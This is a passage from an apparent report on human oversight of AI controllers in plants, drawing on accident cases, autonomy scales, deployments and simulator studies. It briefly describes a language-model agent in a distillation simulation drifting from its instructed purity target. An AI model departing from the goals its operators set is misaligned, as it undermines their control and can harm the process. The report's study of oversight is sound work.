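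These times do not apply directly to a plant, where the operator may have to find a fault first. They do suggest that a drill on the tank should measure the time until the level is under control rather than the time to the first action, because an operator may act within five seconds but close the wrong valve.

### Experiments with AI decision support

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model assistant or an ordinary dashboard for three manufacturing tasks that required increasing amounts of information. People using the assistant reported a lower mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

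Participants' self-rated skill with data did not reliably affect these results. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with charts that stay on the screen and evidence that users can check. The participants worked online with data that did not change, so the experiment tested the kind of decision a production manager makes at a desk rather than one made in an emergency, when the data changes while the operator types a question.

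*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment closer to live control, with scenarios that included a critical alarm and an overflow of alarms. The researchers recorded workload, situational awareness and the time taken to clear the critical alarm. They also measured how far participants' settings departed from the suggestions of an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which they treated as ideal. This is a fair test of whether people follow good advice, but it would penalize a participant who sensibly rejected bad advice. To study oversight, researchers need experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

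*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI outside control rooms. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people reject good advice and accept bad advice. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can add their own errors and biases, and they regard outperforming both the person and the AI as the most demanding goal of oversight.

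### Air France 447, Tempe and Milford Haven

None of the following accidents involved an AI that controlled a plant, but each shows a way in which supervision can fail.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the French investigation agency BEA, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed while the plane was at about 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

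The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, which neither had trained to do at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

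A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the data, and it returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crew therefore faced the conditions Bainbridge had described: an unusual problem, little recent practice, no time to work out what was happening, and misleading feedback on their actions.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car but was not watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

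| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changes several times, and the software never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises a collision danger but delays its response for a second, a feature meant to prevent false alarms |
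| 0.2 seconds | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator of the Uber test car had been looking at a mobile phone and glanced up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two to one. The alert came too late to help, so the design relied entirely on the operator noticing the danger unprompted, after many hours in which the car had usually driven well.

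At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators had too many warnings. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the plant. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The British safety regulator, HSE, found that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, one every 2.4 seconds.

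According to guidance from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, operators can manage up to about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset. Alarms at the Milford Haven refinery came at roughly 25 times that rate. Most of them were also high priority, so the ranking did little to help operators decide which to answer first. An AI that adds warnings to a plant's existing alarms can make such an overload worse, even if each warning is correct.

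### Could the plant run by hand?

Long disuse erodes some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The finding on manual control partly contradicts Bainbridge, who was concerned about hand skills as well as knowledge.

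Early evidence also suggests that using AI can erode people's skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI that highlights growths in the bowel, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

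The 2026 survey on industrial control systems by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, is widely reported as finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, the question was whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode without central SCADA or DCS control. Of 696 respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, which leaves 11% for all other answers.

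Zorz calls these respondents the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, describes them as industrial security professionals. The previous year's report, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), supports Hinton's description, since the four most common jobs among its respondents were all in security. Many of the 40% may therefore have been unable to say because running the plant is someone else's job. Plant operators might answer quite differently, in either direction.

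Security executives were more optimistic than practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's office network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton notes that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives took part. Seven technology suppliers, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks, sponsored the practitioner survey.

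Earlier SANS surveys produced much higher figures, but for less demanding measures. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. In a survey of water companies, it found that 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run manually without the usual control screens. Neither result concerns full production for two days, so the difference between 56% and 15% is not evidence of a decline.

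The 2026 question also describes a much larger loss than losing an AI. If only the AI fails, the plant still has its screens, alarms and PID controllers, and its fallback may need little manual work. The 15% figure is therefore better evidence of how few organisations are confident in their last resort than of how many could operate without AI.

Staffing is part of the difficulty. If a site had 30 tanks like the example, each filled ten times a day for 700 seconds, two days of operation would involve 600 deliveries and about 117 hours of filling. Even if the deliveries were spread evenly, at least three people would have to stand at the valves at all times. Those people may not be available or may never have done the work together. In the 2026 survey, 68% said losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Executives reported that their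 incident exercises required plant managers and frontline operators, who would run the process by hand, in only 58% of cases. Christopher found that a third of organisations tested the recovery of their control systems and 16% had never formally tested their plans for keeping operations going.

### What helps

Simulator practice is the usual remedy for lost skills. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast reactions required a realistic one. How predictable the training is also matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots with emergencies they had practised. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented in its familiar form, but more slowly and less consistently when it was unexpected. Landman and colleagues (2018), in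 *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, trained 20 pilots with either predictable or varied scenarios. The pilots with varied training did better in a surprise test, which is encouraging, though the groups were small.

If the level gauge stuck at 7 metres in every tank drill, operators would mainly learn to recognise that one fault. Drills would work better if they varied the fault, the level and the time of day, and sometimes included no fault.

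Regular manual control keeps operators familiar with how the real plant behaves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of it in each shift. Manual control can also improve monitoring as well as skill. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, ten minutes of manual control made volunteers better at noticing later automation failures. It is much less certain whether such sessions keep plant operators ready over several years.

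If five operators share the work on the tank and each fills it by hand once a week, they handle 260 of its 3,650 yearly deliveries, or about 7%. The owner loses roughly that share of the AI's benefit and accepts some extra mistakes. Without this practice, if an operator had to take over from the AI twice a year, each of the five would do so only once every two and a half years on average. Practice sessions should take place when the trip works and the delivery is not urgent.

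There is direct experimental evidence that better alarms help operators. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 people who had ordinary alarms with 23 who had prioritised ones in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students. In the hardest scenario, the cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors and kept the reactor under control longer. In the two scenarios without a flood of alarms, neither error rates nor response times differed significantly between the groups.

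The researchers tested 31 differences between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for errors (p = 0.034) is weak on its own, but the result for time under control (p = 0.002) is stronger. Showing the procedures on the screen instead of on paper helped less clearly. It sped up responses in the easiest scenario but made no significant difference to errors there.

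Reducing the number of alarms also means removing alarms that need no action and grouping alarms that share a cause. If a supply pump stops, the operator needs one message about the pump rather than separate alarms for pressure, flow and delivery time. A detector with a high false-alarm rate would undo much of this reduction.

Displays that show uncertainty can help people judge when to pay attention. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots in a simulator an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw updated confidence levels for the aid's advice had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. In a driving simulator, Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, found that drivers who saw the car's level of confidence in its ability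 took over faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road, which is safe only if the displayed confidence is accurate.

An AI can be confident but wrong, particularly in conditions unlike its training data. On the tank, the screen could show the level predicted for one minute ahead as a range, such as 9.0 to 9.3 metres, and the operator could then compare it with the actual level. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend structured displays of uncertainty, although an operator can still ignore them.

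Planted test faults let operators see faults more often than real ones occur. Airport security, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a simulated process-control task with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, though some still did not check enough.

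Test faults also let the owner measure how often operators miss a fault. If the owner plants one a week on the tank and the operators miss 5 of 52, the best estimate of their miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 21%. This estimate is much better than an assumed value for the overflow calculation, although operators who expect tests may be more alert than usual. The tests should change only the copy of the readings shown on the operator's screen, never the readings that the AI and the trip use, and should end at once if a real alarm sounds.

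Bainbridge objected to artificially raising the failure rate because operators would then stop trusting the system. An owner can reduce this risk by telling operators that tests take place and revealing each test as soon as they have responded. Frequent tests may still lead some operators to treat a real fault as another drill. With 52 tests and two real events a year, 96% of the faults they see are tests.

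## How much autonomy AI controllers have been given

People cope worse with failures when automation has been choosing the actions, so an owner needs to know exactly which decisions an AI controller makes by itself. Engineers have devised several scales to describe this, but each leaves out something that matters for the fuel tank.

### Scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale of autonomy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater robots. The scale has ten levels.

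| Level | What the computer does | On the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator chooses the inflow |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every permitted inflow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three suitable inflows |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The AI recommends half inflow |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The valve moves when the operator presses a button |
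| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | The valve moves after 30 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The AI moves the valve and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The operator can look up the change in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | The AI reports only the changes it rates as important |
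| 10 | Acts and ignores people | The operator has neither a screen nor a stop button |

A veto period, as at Level 6, delays action just as waiting for approval does. If the period also applies to closing the valve, the fuel rises another 15 centimetres at full inflow while the operator decides. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports, so an owner could move an AI from Level 7 to Level 8 by switching off a message.

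Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation. An AI that predicts how full the tank will get but leaves the valve to the operator has a high level of automation for analysis and a low one for action.

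Even this leaves out the operating envelope, the conditions in which tests have shown that a system works and its owner allows it to act. It also leaves out who takes over outside those conditions. Suppose a company has two tanks like the one in the example.

| | Tank A | Tank B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | All data arrive automatically | An employee types in the size of each delivery |
| Analysing | The AI predicts the level | The AI predicts the level |
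| Deciding | The AI chooses the inflow | The AI chooses the inflow |
| Acting | The AI moves the valve | The AI moves the valve |
| Operating envelope | One supply pump, levels from 2 to 8 metres | Any number of pumps, any level |
| Who takes over | A PID controller, within a second | An employee ten minutes away |

Both AIs act first and then inform the operator, so both are at Level 7. At full inflow, the fuel rises 3 metres in ten minutes, so if the AI on Tank B fails with the valve fully open and the level above 7 metres, the employee will arrive too late and only the trip can prevent an overflow. A typing error can also mislead the AI on Tank B, although its decisions are as automatic as those on Tank A.

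The scale for driving does include the operating envelope and the fallback. SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation from Level 0, where the car provides at most warnings and brief emergency help, to Level 5, where it can drive anywhere a person could. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions, but it can stop safely without a person. If a second supply pump started unexpectedly, a Level 3 controller on the tank would alert the operator to take over, whereas a Level 4 controller would close the valve. The level does not specify how wide the conditions are, so a shuttle on one private road and a taxi service covering a whole city can both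 be at Level 4.

Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues at the automation company ABB adapted this approach to process plants in *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (2020). At Level 0 people run the plant without assistance, and at Level 1 the system assists them. At Level 2 it occasionally takes control at the operator's request. At Level 3 it controls the process in certain situations, while people confirm its solutions or act as the fallback. At Level 4 it has full control in those situations and people may only supervise, and at Level 5 it runs the plant in all situations. This scale suits plants better than the driving one, but a plant can contain hundreds of control loops, so a plant at Level 3 might have one AI-controlled valve or a hundred.

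Specifying the envelope takes more work than choosing a level of autonomy. Suppose the tank's behaviour depends on the starting level, the number of pumps, the temperature and the type of fuel, and an engineer divides each into three categories. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Testing each with five deliveries would take 405 deliveries, or about 40 days at ten a day, if every combination came up equally often. But some combinations, such as three pumps on a freezing night, may not occur for years. The engineer can test those in a simulator or exclude them from the envelope.

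### Cooling data centres and large buildings

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from Google's AI lab DeepMind, introduced in 2016, that recommended cooling settings for operators to apply. The operators learned from it, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018, the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

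Every five minutes, this system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It rules out actions that would break a safety limit or that it has little confidence in. The AI runs on remote servers, so a control system at the data centre checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules then take over without a sudden jump in output. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. This gave up some of the possible savings, and Google planned to widen the range later.

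According to Gamble and Gao, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, though Google is the only source for this result. The figure compares the electricity used per unit of cooling with the same system's past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of it. It also covers only cooling, so if cooling took 10% of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving would cut total electricity use by 3%.

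The evidence for data centres has not improved much since. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) still cites Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy as the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that evidence from real installations lags behind the algorithms, and that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulated savings.

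The best evidence comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports tests of an AI on the cooling plants of two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI could change 12 settings, including temperature targets and which machines were running. It had to obey 59 rules about its actions and keep 24 predicted quantities, such as water temperatures, within limits.

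To choose an action, the AI drew 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the rules. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 limited quantities for each combination. For a quantity with an upper limit u, the AI kept a combination only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions and α sets the degree of caution. For example, suppose chilled water must stay below 8 °C, the average prediction is 7.6 °C and α is 1. A spread of 0.3 gives 7.9, so the combination passes. A spread of 0.6 gives 8.2, and the AI rejects it because the networks disagree too much. From the remaining combinations the AI usually chose one with low predicted energy use, but it sometimes tried a less certain one in order to learn.

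Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day on the latest data, so the controller kept changing during the trial. They therefore relied on fixed safeguards. The building's own control system checked each command for safety and could modify it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI handed control back to the conventional rules whenever it found no safe action.

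The training data came from months in which the conventional rules had made almost the same choices, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings the AI would control. Their predictions fitted the old data well but were useless for comparing actions. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting slightly and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. A tank AI trained only on years of identical deliveries could have the same weakness.

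To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It stayed within most limits about as consistently as the conventional controller. It saved less in hot weather with high demand, probably because the machines were already near full capacity, which left it fewer choices.

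This comparison is much fairer than one with past performance, and the engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand. But the team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the building controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts the result as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it comes from two field experiments rather than a long-term deployment.

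### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa tested an AI controller for 35 days at a Japanese chemical plant now owned by ENEOS Materials, and the plant then adopted it permanently. The AI controls two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and to use as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needed less steam.

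Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company moved an AI from simulation to control of the plant's valves. The team trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and resumed training if they could not explain an action or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, the AI only recommended settings, and operators manually entered those they accepted. When the AI took over the valves, fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms and automatic safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control.

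In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of a plant's staff recalls that during a 35-day test of AI control, operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had the power to intervene but seemed to doubt their authority to use it, which could have caused a delay in an emergency.

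ENEOS says the AI ran for all 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) bases this figure on the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not apply to the whole plant. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff hope to reduce that to 2%.

An ENEOS manager said at a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the AI had been in service for more than four years without any problem caused by the model. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's report of the talk, so all these results come from the supplier and its customer. If accurate, the record is impressive for an industrial AI, but it is too short to establish a very low failure rate. With no failures in four years, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 failures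 a year, so the column still needs its separate safety equipment.

The record may also cover more than one version of the model. In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a more stable version started work in April 2022, after a shutdown, and that staff were still refining the model. Any replacement for the current version will start with a much shorter record.

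Yokogawa has since tried the method on a larger process. At the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several coordinated AI controllers manage the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The companies trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

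### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine in which researchers hope to produce energy from nuclear fusion. It uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to approve individual commands, so the controller must be automatic, whether or not it is an AI.

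DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL pioneered learned control of plasma shape on the TCV tokamak. Their follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), acknowledges that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback, and reports improvements in accuracy and training time. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a related method, but still lists routine use as future work.

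An experiment on EXL-50U, a tokamak in China, shows why the operating envelope matters. Its plasma is tall and narrow, and a small vertical movement grows exponentially unless corrected. Of 251 experimental runs, 38% ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement caused about three-quarters of these losses. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let an AI set the voltage of the coil that corrects this movement. In their simulator, the controllers acted every 0.1 milliseconds.

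The AI took over only for a preset period, and the usual control system ran the machine before and after. The AI kept the plasma stable during that period in more than ten runs. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last tenth of a second under the usual PID controller with the first tenth under the AI. Both controllers typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, and the AI used less voltage in all seven. The plasma may have been easier to control in one of the two periods, since they were not simultaneous.

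In one run, the AI had control from 550 to 750 milliseconds after the start. At 650 milliseconds the electric current in the plasma began to fall, and the AI's control became visibly worse because the plasma no longer behaved like the simulated one. The researchers had given the AI control for a fixed period, even though its performance depended on the current. It would have been better to return control to the PID controller as soon as the current began to fall.

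In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI a harder task on DIII-D, a tokamak in the United States. It adjusted particle beams, gas and microwave heating to control either the plasma's rotation or its temperature at many points. The AI practiced in a simulator trained on about 16,000 past runs. It then controlled one real run for each task, for about two and a half seconds.

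The AI controller's typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for temperature. The temperature was already rising steeply when the AI took over, and it stayed too high for most of the run. Sonker and colleagues describe the two runs as demonstrations rather than statistical evidence of an improvement.

Their simulations also show how much a controller depends on the quality of its inputs. The past data consisted of smooth measurements that computers had reconstructed after each run, while a live controller receives noisier ones. A rotation controller trained on the smooth data scored −1,032 on imitation live signals (zero is perfect). Training with imitation live signals improved the score to −405. The researchers did not train the AI to handle sensor or actuator failures, which they say are common on the real machine.

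### A power-grid control room

When a forecast shows that a power line will carry too much current, grid operators can switch other lines or connections to reroute some of the current. GridOptions is a program that searches the enormous number of possible switching combinations for useful ones. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first decision-support tool for this kind of switching in real control rooms.

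*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a tool that looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans. The operators choose one or none, and carry out the switching themselves. This is Level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the tool fails, operators can go back to working out the plans themselves, provided they stay in practice.

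The tool's main benefit is probably a wider choice of plans, but operators have to judge each plan before the overload occurs. One suggestion in the framework is for the tool to check whether a recommendation fits what operators already know about the grid. This might make a good plan easier to accept, but it could also discourage operators from choosing unfamiliar plans that they would not have found themselves.

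### The installations compared

| System | What the AI may change | How often | Limits | Who can stop it, and fallback | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Every 5 minutes | Narrowed range, checks by the AI and on site | Operators, at any time; conventional rules | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Gamble and Gao |
| Two commercial cooling plants | 12 settings and switches | Every 5 minutes | 59 rules on actions, 24 predicted limits | The building's control system; conventional rules | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues |
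| ENEOS distillation column | Two valves | Replaces adjustments every 15 minutes or so | Fixed rules, separate safety systems | Operators; conventional control | About 40% less steam for level control | Yokogawa |
| EXL-50U tokamak | Voltage of one coil | Every 0.1 milliseconds in simulation | A preset period in each run | Automatic return to the usual controller | Errors of 1 to 5 mm, similar to PID | Xing and colleagues |
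| DIII-D tokamak | Beams, gas and microwave heating | Data in steps of 20 milliseconds | One period of 2.5 seconds in each run | AI control limited to the preset period | Errors of 20% and 52% | Sonker and colleagues |
| GridOptions | Nothing; it recommends switching | Up to 24 hours ahead | Operators carry out every action | Operators ignore it and plan for themselves | In use in control rooms | *Power Grid Topology Control* |

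Companies have given AI direct control of individual tasks, but none of these systems runs an entire plant. The AI adjusts a few valves or settings, and a conventional system can usually take over. At Google and ENEOS, the AI first recommended actions, so engineers could compare its choices with their own on the real process before a mistake could affect the equipment.

How much autonomy an AI controller gets depends on how fast the process changes, how much work it would take people to make the decisions, and how much harm a bad decision could do. Plasmas change too fast for a person to approve each action. Cooling systems and distillation columns change slowly enough for an operator to enter each setting, but companies automated this step because doing it all day was tedious and took staff time. Grid operators make far fewer such decisions, so automating them would save little work, and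 a bad one could cut off many customers. They therefore make each decision themselves.

The size of the benefit also depends on what the AI replaces. The 40% saving at ENEOS is relative to manual control of a process that conventional controllers could not handle. In the commercial buildings, where the AI replaced well-tuned automation, it saved 9% and 13%. On EXL-50U, the AI controller was about as accurate as the existing PID controller. An ENEOS manager advised leaving conventional controllers in place where they already work well.

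The developers or their customers measured all the results in the table. Companies are also more likely to publicise an AI that works than one they had to remove, so these cases cannot show how often such projects fail.

### Language-model agents

The controllers in these installations do one job, and most learned it from data about their own process or a simulation of it. A language-model agent can take on many jobs from written instructions, which makes it much quicker to set up but harder to test. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that some companies are exploring AI agents in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms, but gives no performance results for these agents. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks.

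Most of the measured results come from simulators. In the chemical-plant simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, agents could start spare pumps and change set points without human approval. Without an agent, the plant kept running in only 2 of the 20 fault scenarios. Agents kept it running in 7 to 13 when no filter checked their commands, depending on the model, and even the best combination of agent and filter kept it running in only 15. These were small language models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

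The agent in Rosenthal's distillation simulation had the correct purity target in its instructions but drifted to a wrong one. This is a different kind of error from a cooling model's poor prediction, and it means an owner needs to check the agent's goal as well as its commands. A program can do this by comparing each new target with the approved specification, which the agent should not be able to change.

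*Narrow and Deep* used a real air-handling test plant, and Kersting and Benndorf used a real disc-sorting machine, but neither test is comparable in scale to several years of continuous production.

Newer models still have difficulty with physical robot tasks. *Import AI 483* (Clark, 2026) reports results from WorldLeague, a National University of Singapore benchmark of 60 simulated robot tasks, such as finding a route, arranging objects or restoring a scene. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 of the 60 (21.67%), GPT-6.1-Sol completed nine and GPT-6 Astra completed eight. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the top-scoring model, though the university built the benchmark.

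These scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would run a cooling plant. A robot has to interpret images and move through space, while a plant agent mainly reads numbers and chooses set points. Conventional controllers carry out the plant agent's decisions, and many set points need to change only every few minutes. Researchers have begun to test agents on such tasks. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a benchmark for reinforcement learning and AI agents on liquid cooling in data centres.

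Generative AI can also adapt the controller instead of choosing its individual settings, as *DCoPilot* (2026) proposes for data centres. The autonomy scales describe this arrangement poorly. Suppose a language model rewrites the tank controller's rules once a month and an engineer approves each new version. That would be Level 5, because the rules can't change without approval, but the new controller then sends about 2.6 million valve commands before the next review, and the engineer sees none of them. The owner should record one level for changing the controller and another for moving the valve.

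A plant whose AI agent depends on an outside supplier also needs a fallback in case the supplier fails. Lee asks what would happen if an AI application became unavailable overnight, for example after a fall in the AI market, and whether the plant could still run manually or with its older systems. ENEOS can return to conventional control, but a new plant built around an agent may have no older system. Its owner can test whether the plant runs without the agent by switching the agent off for a day while the process is stable and staff are ready to step in.

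## Should a person keep the final say

A person can have the final say by approving an action beforehand, overriding it as it happens, or setting limits that the AI cannot change. Operators at Google and ENEOS can take control back from the AI, but nobody could approve each command an AI gives to control a fusion plasma. An argument for one of these powers may not justify the others.

### The argument for human authority

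The argument has five premises.

1. AI controllers fail in situations unlike their training.
2. Such failures can be grave and irreversible.
3. People can recognise some of them in time.
4. No automatic safeguard covers them all.
5. Someone must be answerable for the harm.

If all five are true, a person should be able to overrule the AI. Each one is open to an objection.

People also do badly in unfamiliar situations, especially under stress, but people and AI tend to fail at different things. Henry Liu, who leads a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, estimates that about 95% of self-driving cars' accidents and disengagements (when the automation gives up control) happen in situations that are routine for people. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), which quotes Liu, gives the example of cars driving into flood water. In October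 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it, whereas a human driver would probably have stayed put.

Most of an AI's actions cannot do grave harm, so the second premise does not justify human control over every command. A defender of human authority can accept this and argue for human control only over actions that could do lasting damage. But small actions can add up to a large one, as happened when the purity target drifted in Rosenthal's distillation simulation.

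The experiments on vigilance and automation bias count against the third premise, but it requires only that people catch some failures. An owner can test this for a particular process by planting faults and counting how many the operators catch. If they catch almost none, the premise is false for that process, and giving them the final say does not protect anyone.

An owner could also add trips and filters until the remaining risk is negligible, and engineers can test a trip far more thoroughly than they can test a person. However, a trip stops only the hazards someone specified. An operator who smells petrol where there should be none can close a valve without knowing the cause. This is a good reason to give operators a working stop button, but it does not show that they should approve every delivery.

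A company can be held responsible even if nobody approves individual commands. Courts convicted five companies after the Buncefield explosion. But a company acts through its staff, so if none of them had any power over the AI, nobody could correct the AI after an accident. Someone must have that power, though it need not be the operator on shift.

### The argument for letting the machine act

The opposing argument has four premises.

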